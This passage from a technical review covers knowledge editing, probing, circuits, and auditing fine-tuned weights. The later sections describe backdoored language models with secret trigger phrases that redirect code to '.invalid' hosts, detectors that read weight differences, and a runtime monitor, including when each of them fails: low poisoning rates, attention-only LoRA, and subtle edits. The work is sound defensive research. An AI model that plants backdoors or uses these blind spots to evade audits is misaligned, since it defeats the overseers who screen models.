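A correct edit should sometimes change other answers. If an edit gives somebody a new father, for example, the father's other children should become that person's siblings. Cohen and colleagues introduced the term "ripple effects" for such changes in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), along with a benchmark, RippleEdits. Later researchers also use the term for unwanted changes. Cohen and colleagues got the best results by leaving the weights alone and stating the new fact in the prompt. Evidently, the models could draw some conclusions from a fact in the prompt that they did not draw when the same fact was in their weights.

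*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often edited models get the facts that logically follow from an edit right. For example, a model edited to name a different US president should also name a different first lady. After MEMIT edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 18.6% of these implied facts right. Dong and colleagues then used rules, such as that the first lady is the president's spouse, to work out the implied facts and edited those in too. This raised the figure to 58.7%, but success on the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. An improved version of MEMIT avoided most of that loss.

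So someone who wants an edited model to reflect the consequences of a new fact mostly has to edit them in one by one. The true rate of inference may be somewhat higher than 18.6%, because some RippleEdits questions also depend on another fact that the model has wrong. For example, if an edit changes which university a person attended and the model has the wrong city for that university, it will give the wrong city for where the person studied, even if it reasons correctly from the edit.

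Wanted and unwanted changes also tend to occur together. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied five editing methods to GPT-J and measured both kinds of change on RippleEdits. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. For ROME, the figures were 60.5% and 65.9%.

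That is far more damage than Meng and colleagues found, probably largely because the questions differed. They tested for damage with questions about other subjects, while RippleEdits also includes questions about the edited subject, such as a player's nationality after an edit to the player's team. In ROME's algebra, all questions that begin with the same subject share a key, so they all receive the whole change.

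Huang and colleagues found patterns that fit this explanation. Damage was more common when the protected facts' keys were closer to the edited fact's key, and when the protected facts lay close together. Wanted changes were most common when keys were moderately close, and could become rarer when keys were very close but the facts needed different new answers. These are correlations in naturally occurring facts, so they don't establish that overlapping keys caused the damage.

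In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a network of 432,562 verified facts in which two facts are neighbours if they share a person, place or thing. They fine-tuned four recent models, with 2 to 31 billion weights, on false facts such as Lyon being the capital of France. Then they tested each model on facts up to five links away that it had previously answered correctly. They call a fact popular if many other facts in the network have the same answer.

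In all four models, well-connected facts were more likely than rare ones to become wrong after a nearby fact was updated. Updates to popular facts also tended to damage more of the facts around them, though this pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B and noisier in the others.

Similarity between names explained little of the damage to neighbouring facts; the overall correlation was 0.05. When two names were nearly identical, the neighbouring fact became wrong 63.5% of the time, compared with about 35% for dissimilar names, but fewer than 1% of pairs had nearly identical names.

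Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the pattern to reduce the damage. While fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, they penalised changes in the model's answers to a small set of other questions, chosen from parts of the network unconnected to the update. Without this penalty, 79.8% of the tested facts became wrong. Protecting random questions reduced this to 74.7%, rare ones to 71.6% and popular ones to 68.0%. The improvement suggests that popularity matters, though most of the tested facts still became wrong.

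### Forecasting the damage

To find out whether damage follows a general pattern, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured it at many distances from the target. For a change aimed at a concept c, they define the ripple effect as a curve:

R(x) = average of U(θ, c′) − U(θ′, c′) over all concepts c′ at distance x from c

θ and θ′ are the weights before and after, and U is the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about c′. A separate program turns Wikipedia articles into vectors, and two concepts are close if their vectors point in similar directions. The benchmark has 352,961 questions around 584 topics in biology related to weapons, such as the 2001 anthrax attacks.

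Rinberg and colleagues used it to test eight unlearning methods, which train a model to lose dangerous knowledge, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell most near the target, and for nearly all the methods it recovered with distance. The recovery was smooth with ELM, while TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses at every distance.

ELM produced nearly identical curves in models from four families, with 7 to 34 billion weights, and a second method, RMU, did so in the two where it was tested. A developer could therefore measure the curve in one model and roughly estimate the average damage in another. This is one of the more stable regularities in the field, but the evidence covers only two methods and one subject area. It also links a training method only to an average loss of accuracy, so someone who had only the changed weights could not use it to tell which facts were gone.

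The models did much worse on the original test questions about dangerous biology than on new questions about the same or closely related topics. The methods seem to have suppressed particular wordings more than the underlying knowledge, much as Guo and colleagues found with some edits.

Predicting which facts an edit will disturb requires a finer measure. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposed GradSim, which compares the gradients of two facts, much as the kernel in the last section does. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, found a simpler measure that works better. Their method, CLaRE, runs the unedited model on both facts, takes the residual stream at the last subject token of each, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

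CLaRE(i, j) = hᵢ·hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

They take the vectors h from the last layer that causal tracing identifies as important for facts. Tracing is therefore useful here, even though an editor can't use it to choose the right layer for a particular fact.

To test the forecasts, Baser and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, with one fact to edit and one to watch in each pair. They edited the first fact with each of five methods and measured how much the second changed, both in the probability of its original answer and in the scores of all possible next tokens. The table gives rank correlations between the forecast and the measured change, where 1 means the forecast ranked all the pairs correctly. Each range covers the five editing methods.

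| Model | Original answer: GradSim | Original answer: CLaRE | All scores: GradSim | All scores: CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

CLaRE's correlations were 62.2% higher on average, and it ran 2.74 times as fast because it needs no gradients. The absolute correlations matter more than the percentage, and even the lowest, 0.70, is high for a forecast that uses only the unedited model. The results held for five editing methods. They may somewhat overstate CLaRE's accuracy, because Baser and colleagues selected pairs that covered a wide range of movement. The order would probably be harder to predict in a random sample, where most facts might barely move.

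The forecast ranks facts by how far they will move, but it does not predict whether an answer will become wrong or what will replace it. The formula does not include the new answer, so the forecast is the same whether an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris or to Rome. The ranking is enough to choose which facts to protect or retest after an edit, but seeing the new answers requires running the edited model.

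## What probes and circuits leave undetermined

Guo and colleagues used probes to choose which layers to edit, but a probe predicts a property of the input from a model's activations and does not examine the weights at all. The most common kind is linear. For an activation vector h, it computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where the researcher fits W and b on labelled examples, and g turns the resulting scores into a prediction. With only two possible answers, the prediction comes down to the sign of w·h + b for a single vector w. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the first is near 1 for positive film reviews and near −1 for negative ones. Then w = (1, 0) and b = 0 classify every review correctly.

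The model may still not use that number. If the next layer computes 5h₂, the model's answer depends only on the second activation, but the probe on the first is just as accurate. High accuracy therefore shows only that the activations contain the information.

Different weights can also produce the same activations on all of a probe's examples. Suppose an activation is a weighted sum of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in another. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, both models produce the same activations, and the same probe fits both. But their activations differ on the input (1, −1), and an editor would have to change a different weight in each model.

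### Information that is present but unused

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To choose a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket still open. It does not strictly need the number of open brackets, but probes could estimate this depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task.

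Removing the directions that the probe had found for depth did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by almost 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention to a random position. However, further tests on the queries and keys suggested that the attention layer uses depth to determine where to attend, so calling depth "unused" may be too strong.

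Activations can also affect a model's output when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations of object tokens between images changed the models' answers, though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but swapping had no effect. A layer with a low probe score may therefore still need to be included in an edit.

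### Control tasks and causal tests

A flexible probe can also do well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They were probing ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. These have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined

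selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because it could learn almost any labelling of the words. Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent parts of speech best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4.

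*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that probes need a baseline, but that it shouldn't be a control task. In a control task, "love" always has the same tag, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best way to solve the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it unlike the real task. Even a good baseline can only show that the information comes from the activations, and *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

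To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. One method, amnesic probing, removes the part of an activation vector that lies along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

With h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 0), removing the part of h along w leaves (0, 1). If the model then does worse, the removed part mattered. Barez and colleagues point out that if nothing changes, the model may still use the information, because another copy may remain elsewhere. Removal can also damage other information that lies along the same direction. A second method, patching, copies the part along w from one input's activations into another's. If the output shifts accordingly, that part is enough to influence the behaviour.

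Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a causal test to a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions, called features, chosen from a long list. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

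Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Repeating the test with five random seeds gave a smaller contrast, with 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0% of answers changed, respectively. Removing the features that ranked high only for the probe moved the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared features. A developer who adjusted an update until a truth probe gave the desired score could therefore change the score far more than the behaviour.

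The shared features did not control honesty either. Removing 16 of these features made the model output "False" more often but did not make it more accurate. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way.

Even with causal tests, findings still depend on the particular inputs used. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined a common way of measuring whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers average the model's activations on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average on ordinary prompts, and check how well the resulting direction separates new examples. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, all containing the same task, which gave 36 pairs.

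Two directions from the same pair of wordings were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, but directions from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37. The wording also determined whether larger models seemed more aware of being tested. In four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and size was 0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores. Noël concludes that the method is unreliable, not that models fail to represent being tested. Using more wordings would help, but adding test questions would not. It seems necessary to use more wordings when comparing probe scores before and after an update, too.

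### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and usually of the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. This comes closer to a statement about weights, because each component and connection has particular weights behind it. The basic tool is ablation, which removes a component or replaces its activations. Barez and colleagues write the effect of replacing a set of components S as

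effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

where M is a score such as the gap between the right answer and a wrong one. The replacement can be zero, an average, or the activations from another prompt. (Causal tracing is a relative of this method.)

To find a whole circuit, a program can start at the output and work backwards, testing one connection at a time and deleting those whose replacement barely changes the score. A large model has too many connections for this to be practical, so a faster method estimates all the effects at once:

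effect of a connection ≈ (∂M/∂h)·(h_clean − h_corrupt)

Here h is the activation the connection carries, first on the original prompt and then on an altered one. This method needs only two runs of the model and one gradient calculation, but it misses the nonlinear effects of actually replacing one activation with the other.

Researchers then test whether the circuit is necessary, meaning that ablating it damages the behaviour, and whether it is sufficient, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour when they replace everything outside it. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. Neither test rules out other circuits that would also pass.

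### Small networks with thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list every possible circuit. They trained one network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran each circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

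Méloux and colleagues next looked for what each unit in a circuit might compute. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which use different intermediate steps. They accepted an interpretation if it assigned every unit a logic gate that matched the unit's activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

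Starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network did not remove the ambiguity. A search for two XOR algorithms found perfect matches for both, in 159 different arrangements. A perfect match had to predict the result of every intervention on the algorithm's intermediate steps, a stricter test than matching outputs. The weights were the same throughout, so parameter symmetries, which relate different sets of weights, did not cause the ambiguity.

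As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, which gives some reason to hope that a language model's many tasks also limit the number of interpretations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

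On a pragmatic view, an explanation doesn't have to be unique, and it is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. That is a reasonable standard for someone editing weights, but two circuits that both pass the usual tests can still suggest changing different weights. The editor would have to make the changes and test the model to find out which circuit was more useful.

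### Circuits in language models

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies the question in language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights. It starts from a Goodfire demonstration in which removing 18 neurons from a larger model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz instead selected groups of 12 neurons and measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of each group.

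In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and the group's effect held on rephrased and new questions. Replacing the same neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, even though the zeroing results were convincing by the usual standards.

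The two ablations gave different results because the neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question. Zeroing the neurons removed a constant signal that the model needed, but Yavuz found no evidence that they stored anything specific to Paris or Stockholm. An editor who relied on the first test might have changed these neurons to alter the model's answer about one capital and disrupted its answers about all the others.

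The second experiment used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the final answer, Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from the first step ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?") into the full question. Across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons never did. Part of the effect was disruption, since activations copied from an unrelated question also removed most of the final answer's lead over the intermediate one.

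The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its original answer was relatively low, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was high. Yavuz chose the cutoff between high and low confidence after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data. The search covered only the 12 selected neurons, so it could have missed alternatives elsewhere.

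Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would find the same circuit in the same model. The study used GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale varied seven choices: the method of finding the circuit, the kind of ablation, the altered prompts, the score, the rule for the circuit's size, the wording, and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule.

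A fixed program turned each circuit into a short description of which layers dominated and how widely the circuit was spread. The descriptions differed in 73.2% of pairs of analyses. The most common description, at 41.1%, placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common, at 28.5%, placed it in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

Mahale tested whether these circuits performed the same computation in different ways, as in the XOR network, by comparing which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of examples, about as often as their accuracies would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so the analyses had not just picked different but equally good explanations.

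Some of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only which layers dominated, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits, so the discovered circuits did contain some information. The smallest circuits got only about half the examples right, and a strict analyst would have rejected many of them. At 5,000 connections or more, all the descriptions agreed. The study covers one small model and one task, but it shows that a circuit can depend heavily on choices its description leaves out.

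Fixing a single choice reduced the disagreement only modestly. Using the same score in every analysis lowered it from 73.2% to 59.4%, the largest reduction from fixing any of the seven choices. Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points. An analyst who repeated one method on fresh samples could get a stable result and still disagree with someone who used another method.

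### A stable selection of weights for sycophancy

Selecting individual weights can be much more repeatable. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for weights that make a model give in to a user's false claims. If ℓ is the model's loss on a sycophantic answer, which rises as the answer becomes less likely, then setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by approximately

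−w · ∂ℓ/∂w

For a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of −0.2, the predicted change is +0.1, so removing the weight should make the sycophantic answer less likely. Multiplying by w also keeps the score from changing under the simple rescalings that changed Kim's rankings by raw gradients. They averaged this score over 512 sycophantic answers and excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights to zero, about one in ten million of the weights they considered.

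On new questions with familiar wordings, the share of answers that gave way to the user fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. The share also fell on an unfamiliar dataset and under other kinds of pressure. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Most general test scores changed little.

Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection with different examples of sycophancy. They also selected weights for recalling facts and for changing an answer because a reliable source, such as a textbook or an expert, had contradicted it. The table shows the average share of the original 1,000 sycophancy weights that each new selection included.

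| Compared with | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, new examples | 69.9% | 84.7% |
| Updating from reliable sources | 30.2% | 38.8% |
| Factual recall | 0.7% | 1.0% |

So the selection was fairly stable, and about a third of the weights were also among those selected for a useful behaviour. The small overlap with factual recall makes it unlikely that these were simply weights for answering questions. But all the selections used the same scoring method, and Mahale's results suggest that a different method might choose different weights.

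Zeroing the sycophancy weights made both Llama and Qwen less responsive to reliable corrections as well as to users' false claims. Shapira and colleagues measured how far a reliable source moved a model towards the right answer when its first answer was wrong. In Llama, this useful shift fell from 6.14 to 2.86 in log-odds, a scale for comparing probabilities. The shift caused by a user's false claim fell less, from 5.59 to 3.63. In Qwen, the useful shift fell from 24.86 to 18.72 and the harmful one from 16.37 to 9.42.

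Other remedies for sycophancy, prompts that warned a model against agreeing with the user and steering of its activations, also tended to make it follow reliable sources less often. Shapira and colleagues take this as evidence that sycophancy comes largely from relying too heavily on information in the prompt. If they are right, there may be no separate set of sycophancy weights to delete, and a better update would have to change how the model evaluates evidence.

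The experiment does not rule out a cleaner edit. Shapira and colleagues left updating from reliable sources out of the examples they used to protect other behaviours, because they wanted to see whether it would suffer. Adding such examples might preserve more of it, perhaps by removing less sycophancy, but someone would first have to know that it was at risk.

The edit also did not consistently reduce two other forms of sycophancy, excessive praise for users' work and agreement with their moral views. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the word "sycophancy" may cover several distinct behaviours. A developer who wanted to remove only sycophancy would have to specify which of these to remove, and changing the weights selected for one might have little effect on the others.

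## Reading an update from the weight difference alone

Shapira and colleagues needed hundreds of examples of sycophancy to find the weights behind it. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model often has no such examples, because they don't know what the fine-tuning changed. But they can often get the base model and subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's. Several methods are meant to turn that difference into a description of the new behaviour, and most start with the same linear algebra.

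### The main directions of an update

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Every u and v has length one, the u's are perpendicular to each other, and so are the v's. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the sizes of the pieces. For an input x, the update adds this to the matrix's output:

ΔWx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

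So v₁ is the input pattern to which the update responds most strongly, and u₁ is the direction the update adds to the output in response. For example, an update with the rows (0, 5) and (1, 0) has a first piece with σ₁ = 5, v₁ = (0, 1) and u₁ = (1, 0), and a second piece with σ₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), the whole update adds (5, 1), and the first piece alone adds (5, 0).

There is reason to expect the largest pieces to reflect what the model learned. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that each training token changes a matrix by a rank-one piece, made from an error signal and the input the matrix received. A hundred identical pieces of size 1 add up to one piece of size 100, while a hundred mutually perpendicular pieces remain a hundred pieces of size 1. A behaviour that recurs throughout the training data should therefore produce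 a large singular value.

By the same argument, a behaviour that appears in only a few examples may end up far down the list. The top pieces can also leave out most of the change. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) decomposed the weight changes from three full fine-tunes of a small model. In a typical layer, the top 16 directions of the change to the MLP output matrix held only 15% to 19% of that change's squared size.

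### From a direction to words

Two kinds of matrix write directly into the residual stream: the output matrix of each attention layer and the second matrix of each MLP layer. For these, u is a direction in the residual stream, so one can score it against the vocabulary as the model scores its final vector. If E is the matrix that turns the final vector into scores, with one row Eₜ for each token t, then

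score of token t = Eₜ·u

This technique is called the logit lens. The full calculation also includes the scaling of the final normalisation. Suppose the row for "invalid" is (1, 0), the row for "test" is (0, 1) and the row for "print" is (−1, 0). The direction u = (0.9, 0.1) then scores 0.9 for "invalid", 0.1 for "test" and −0.9 for "print", so it seems to be about "invalid".

But the decomposition doesn't fix the sign of u. Reversing both u and v leaves the piece σuvᵀ unchanged, but "print" then gets the highest score. So a word at either end of the ranking may be relevant, and the ranking doesn't show whether the update makes that word more or less likely. Even a random direction gives some word the highest score. Bulut found that, in a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, the top token for a random direction typically scores about 4.7 standard deviations above the average.

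Another weakness of the logit lens is that it ignores how later layers transform a direction from the middle of the model. Petrowitsch and colleagues corrected for this with the J-lens, which multiplies u by a matrix describing how the final residual stream responds, on average over ordinary text, to small changes at u's layer. A refined version, the J++-lens, gives less weight to noisy measurements.

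To compare these methods, they trained Qwen3.5-4B to bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a trigger string, then ranked 72,558 words by how strongly the update's top directions pointed to them. The highest-ranked whale-related word came 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the J-lens and first with the J++-lens, although all three used the same weight difference and singular vectors. The J++-lens gave a better rank than the logit lens in all 12 of their tests, so some failures to read an update may come from how its directions are translated into words.

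### Monitoring the directions while the model runs

*Watch the Weights* uses the singular vectors without translating them. The method takes the top 20 output directions from each attention output matrix and each MLP output matrix, which gives 40 per layer. While the model processes ordinary requests, a program measures the cosine similarity between each token's activations and every direction, and records the highest and lowest values so far. It flags a request if any value falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include it.

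Among n requests of the same kind, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting the highest value for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 requests, though actual rates can be lower.

The table shows how often the method flagged requests that contained a trigger or touched on a subject that the model had been trained to forget or refuse. A request counts as flagged if the method flagged the prompt or the answer. False alarms are ordinary conversations that the method flagged.

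| Kind of update | Flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, LoRA (5 models) | 66.7–100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoors, full fine-tuning (45 models) | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoors, reinforcement learning (5 models) | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of dangerous knowledge (RMU) | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Blocking of harmful content (circuit breakers) | 95.4% | 0.90% |

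The 66.7% comes from a backdoor whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. The method did much better with rarer trigger words. The directions also helped cause the changes, since altering the RMU model's activations along them restored 76.9% of its original score on dangerous biology.

The method can also suggest what a developer emphasised in fine-tuning. For each direction, a language model summarised the conversations, out of a million, that produced the most extreme values. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But no summary for OLMo mentioned politics, even though 1.7% to 3.7% of its fine-tuning examples were political.

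The method requires running the changed model. An auditor uses the weights to choose what to monitor, but learns what each monitored value means from the inputs that push it to extremes. An auditor who runs the method before release will therefore miss a backdoor if none of the test conversations contain its trigger.

### A one-page summary of the weights

Bulut tested whether a language model could find a backdoor in a suspect model without anyone running text through it. The test used Gemma 3 270M, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a secret phrase such as "the Beech trial" made the model write code that contacted a host whose name ended in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

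A script turned each weight difference into a page with two tables of 40 rows. The first lists tokens that line up with the main directions of change, taken from 2,304 directions across 18 layers. For the second, the script took 115 tokens from the answers to six example tasks and passed each token's embedding (its initial vector) through the whole last MLP layer, once with the old weights and once with the new. It then scored the difference between the two outputs against the vocabulary. In one backdoored model, the update raised the scores of "invalid" and four variants of it in the row for "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes made for comparison raised "invalid" there.

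OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read each page along with the example tasks and a short brief on the update's intended effect, which was to improve code for web requests and change nothing else. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. Even that low rate could be a problem if backdoors are rare. If one update in a thousand had a backdoor, a reviewer screening a thousand updates would have to investigate about 22 false alarms for an 85% chance of finding the backdoored one.

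Two checks suggest that the answers depended on the evidence. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 backdoored models when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, but it flagged 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief allowed the redirect.

Making the page took more work than reading it. Bulut wrote a simple rule that looks for rows where the update adds a new word at part of a host name or path. The rule also caught 40 of the 47, but with more false alarms. Averaged over several kinds of test, GPT-6 Astra was right 92.8% of the time and the rule 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

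Bulut also tried running the models in a way that took little compute. The base model and the updated model each processed the six example tasks with their correct answers and without the trigger, for twelve runs in all. A script then listed the tokens that the update had made more likely.

| Evidence and reader | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged |
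|---|---|---|---|
| Weight page, GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 |
| Weight page, simple rule | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | not reported |
| Output comparison, GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 |
| Output comparison, one-line script | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 | 25 of 48 |

The advantage of the output comparison was very large for LoRA adapters, but for full fine-tunes it could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The comparison worked without the trigger because the backdoor had slightly raised the probability of "invalid" even in ordinary answers.

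### Which changes show up in the weights

Bulut designed the page around one kind of backdoor, and it worked much worse on others. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 redirects to ".localhost" and 11 of 16 to ".example". It flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request to another host, but described the change correctly in only one. It flagged none of the 12 that altered a single character of the host name. A second language model proposed two more harmful changes, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 2 of the 16 models with those changes. The page seems to work best when an update replaces one whole word with another in a place the script examines.

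Backdoors are also harder to detect when fewer of the fine-tuning examples contain the trigger. GPT-6 Astra caught 15 of 16 backdoors when 22% of the examples contained it, but 11 of 16 when only 4% did. Six of the seven pages on which it missed the backdoor listed the word "invalid", though usually in only one or two rows. Petrowitsch and colleagues used shares between 20% and 50%, and warn that a real attacker might hide a few poisoned examples in a much larger legitimate dataset.

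The failure on LoRA adapters occurred partly because Bulut's adapters changed only attention matrices, which left the last MLP layer unchanged and the second table empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for 7 of the 48 adapters, but GPT-6 Astra didn't flag any of them.

Other LoRA updates are easier to read. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, studied a strange effect in which a model picks up a preference from data that never mentions it. They told one copy of Qwen3-VL-8B to love cats, for example, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy, trained on those numbers with a LoRA adapter, became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. To find the hidden preference, Amjith and colleagues scored each candidate word w by

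s(w) = sum of ‖d_wᵀΔW‖² over all the matrices that write to the residual stream

Here d_w is the direction that represents the word in the base model at that layer. The score measures how much the update can add along that direction, over all possible inputs. Out of 12,688 English words, the right word ranked first for 24 of 30 adapters and in the top ten for all of them. For most of the other six, the top-ranked word was closely related to the right one, such as "kitten" for cats and "turquoise" for teal. An adapter trained on numbers from a model with no assigned preference did not favour any of the traits.

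So low rank alone does not make an update unreadable. These adapters changed MLP layers as well as attention, and the preference was always present, whereas Bulut's backdoor depended on a trigger. Amjith and colleagues also used the whole update and directions specific to each layer. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most, but in both, the successes depended on having a word for the change. Terry's update would be harder to read. "Southern sports teams" might well appear in such a list, but the list would not show that the model now gave different answers about immigration enforcement.

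### Looking for the trigger

The analysis on Bulut's page can show what a backdoor does but not what triggers it, because it covers tokens one at a time and mostly measures what the update writes to the residual stream. The matrices that read from the residual stream are a better place to look for a trigger, because the model must have learned to detect it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measured how strongly the weight changes in early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking was nearly useless because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens, and the rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes. After this correction, the top token out of 49,152 for a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:" was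 "ledger". The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

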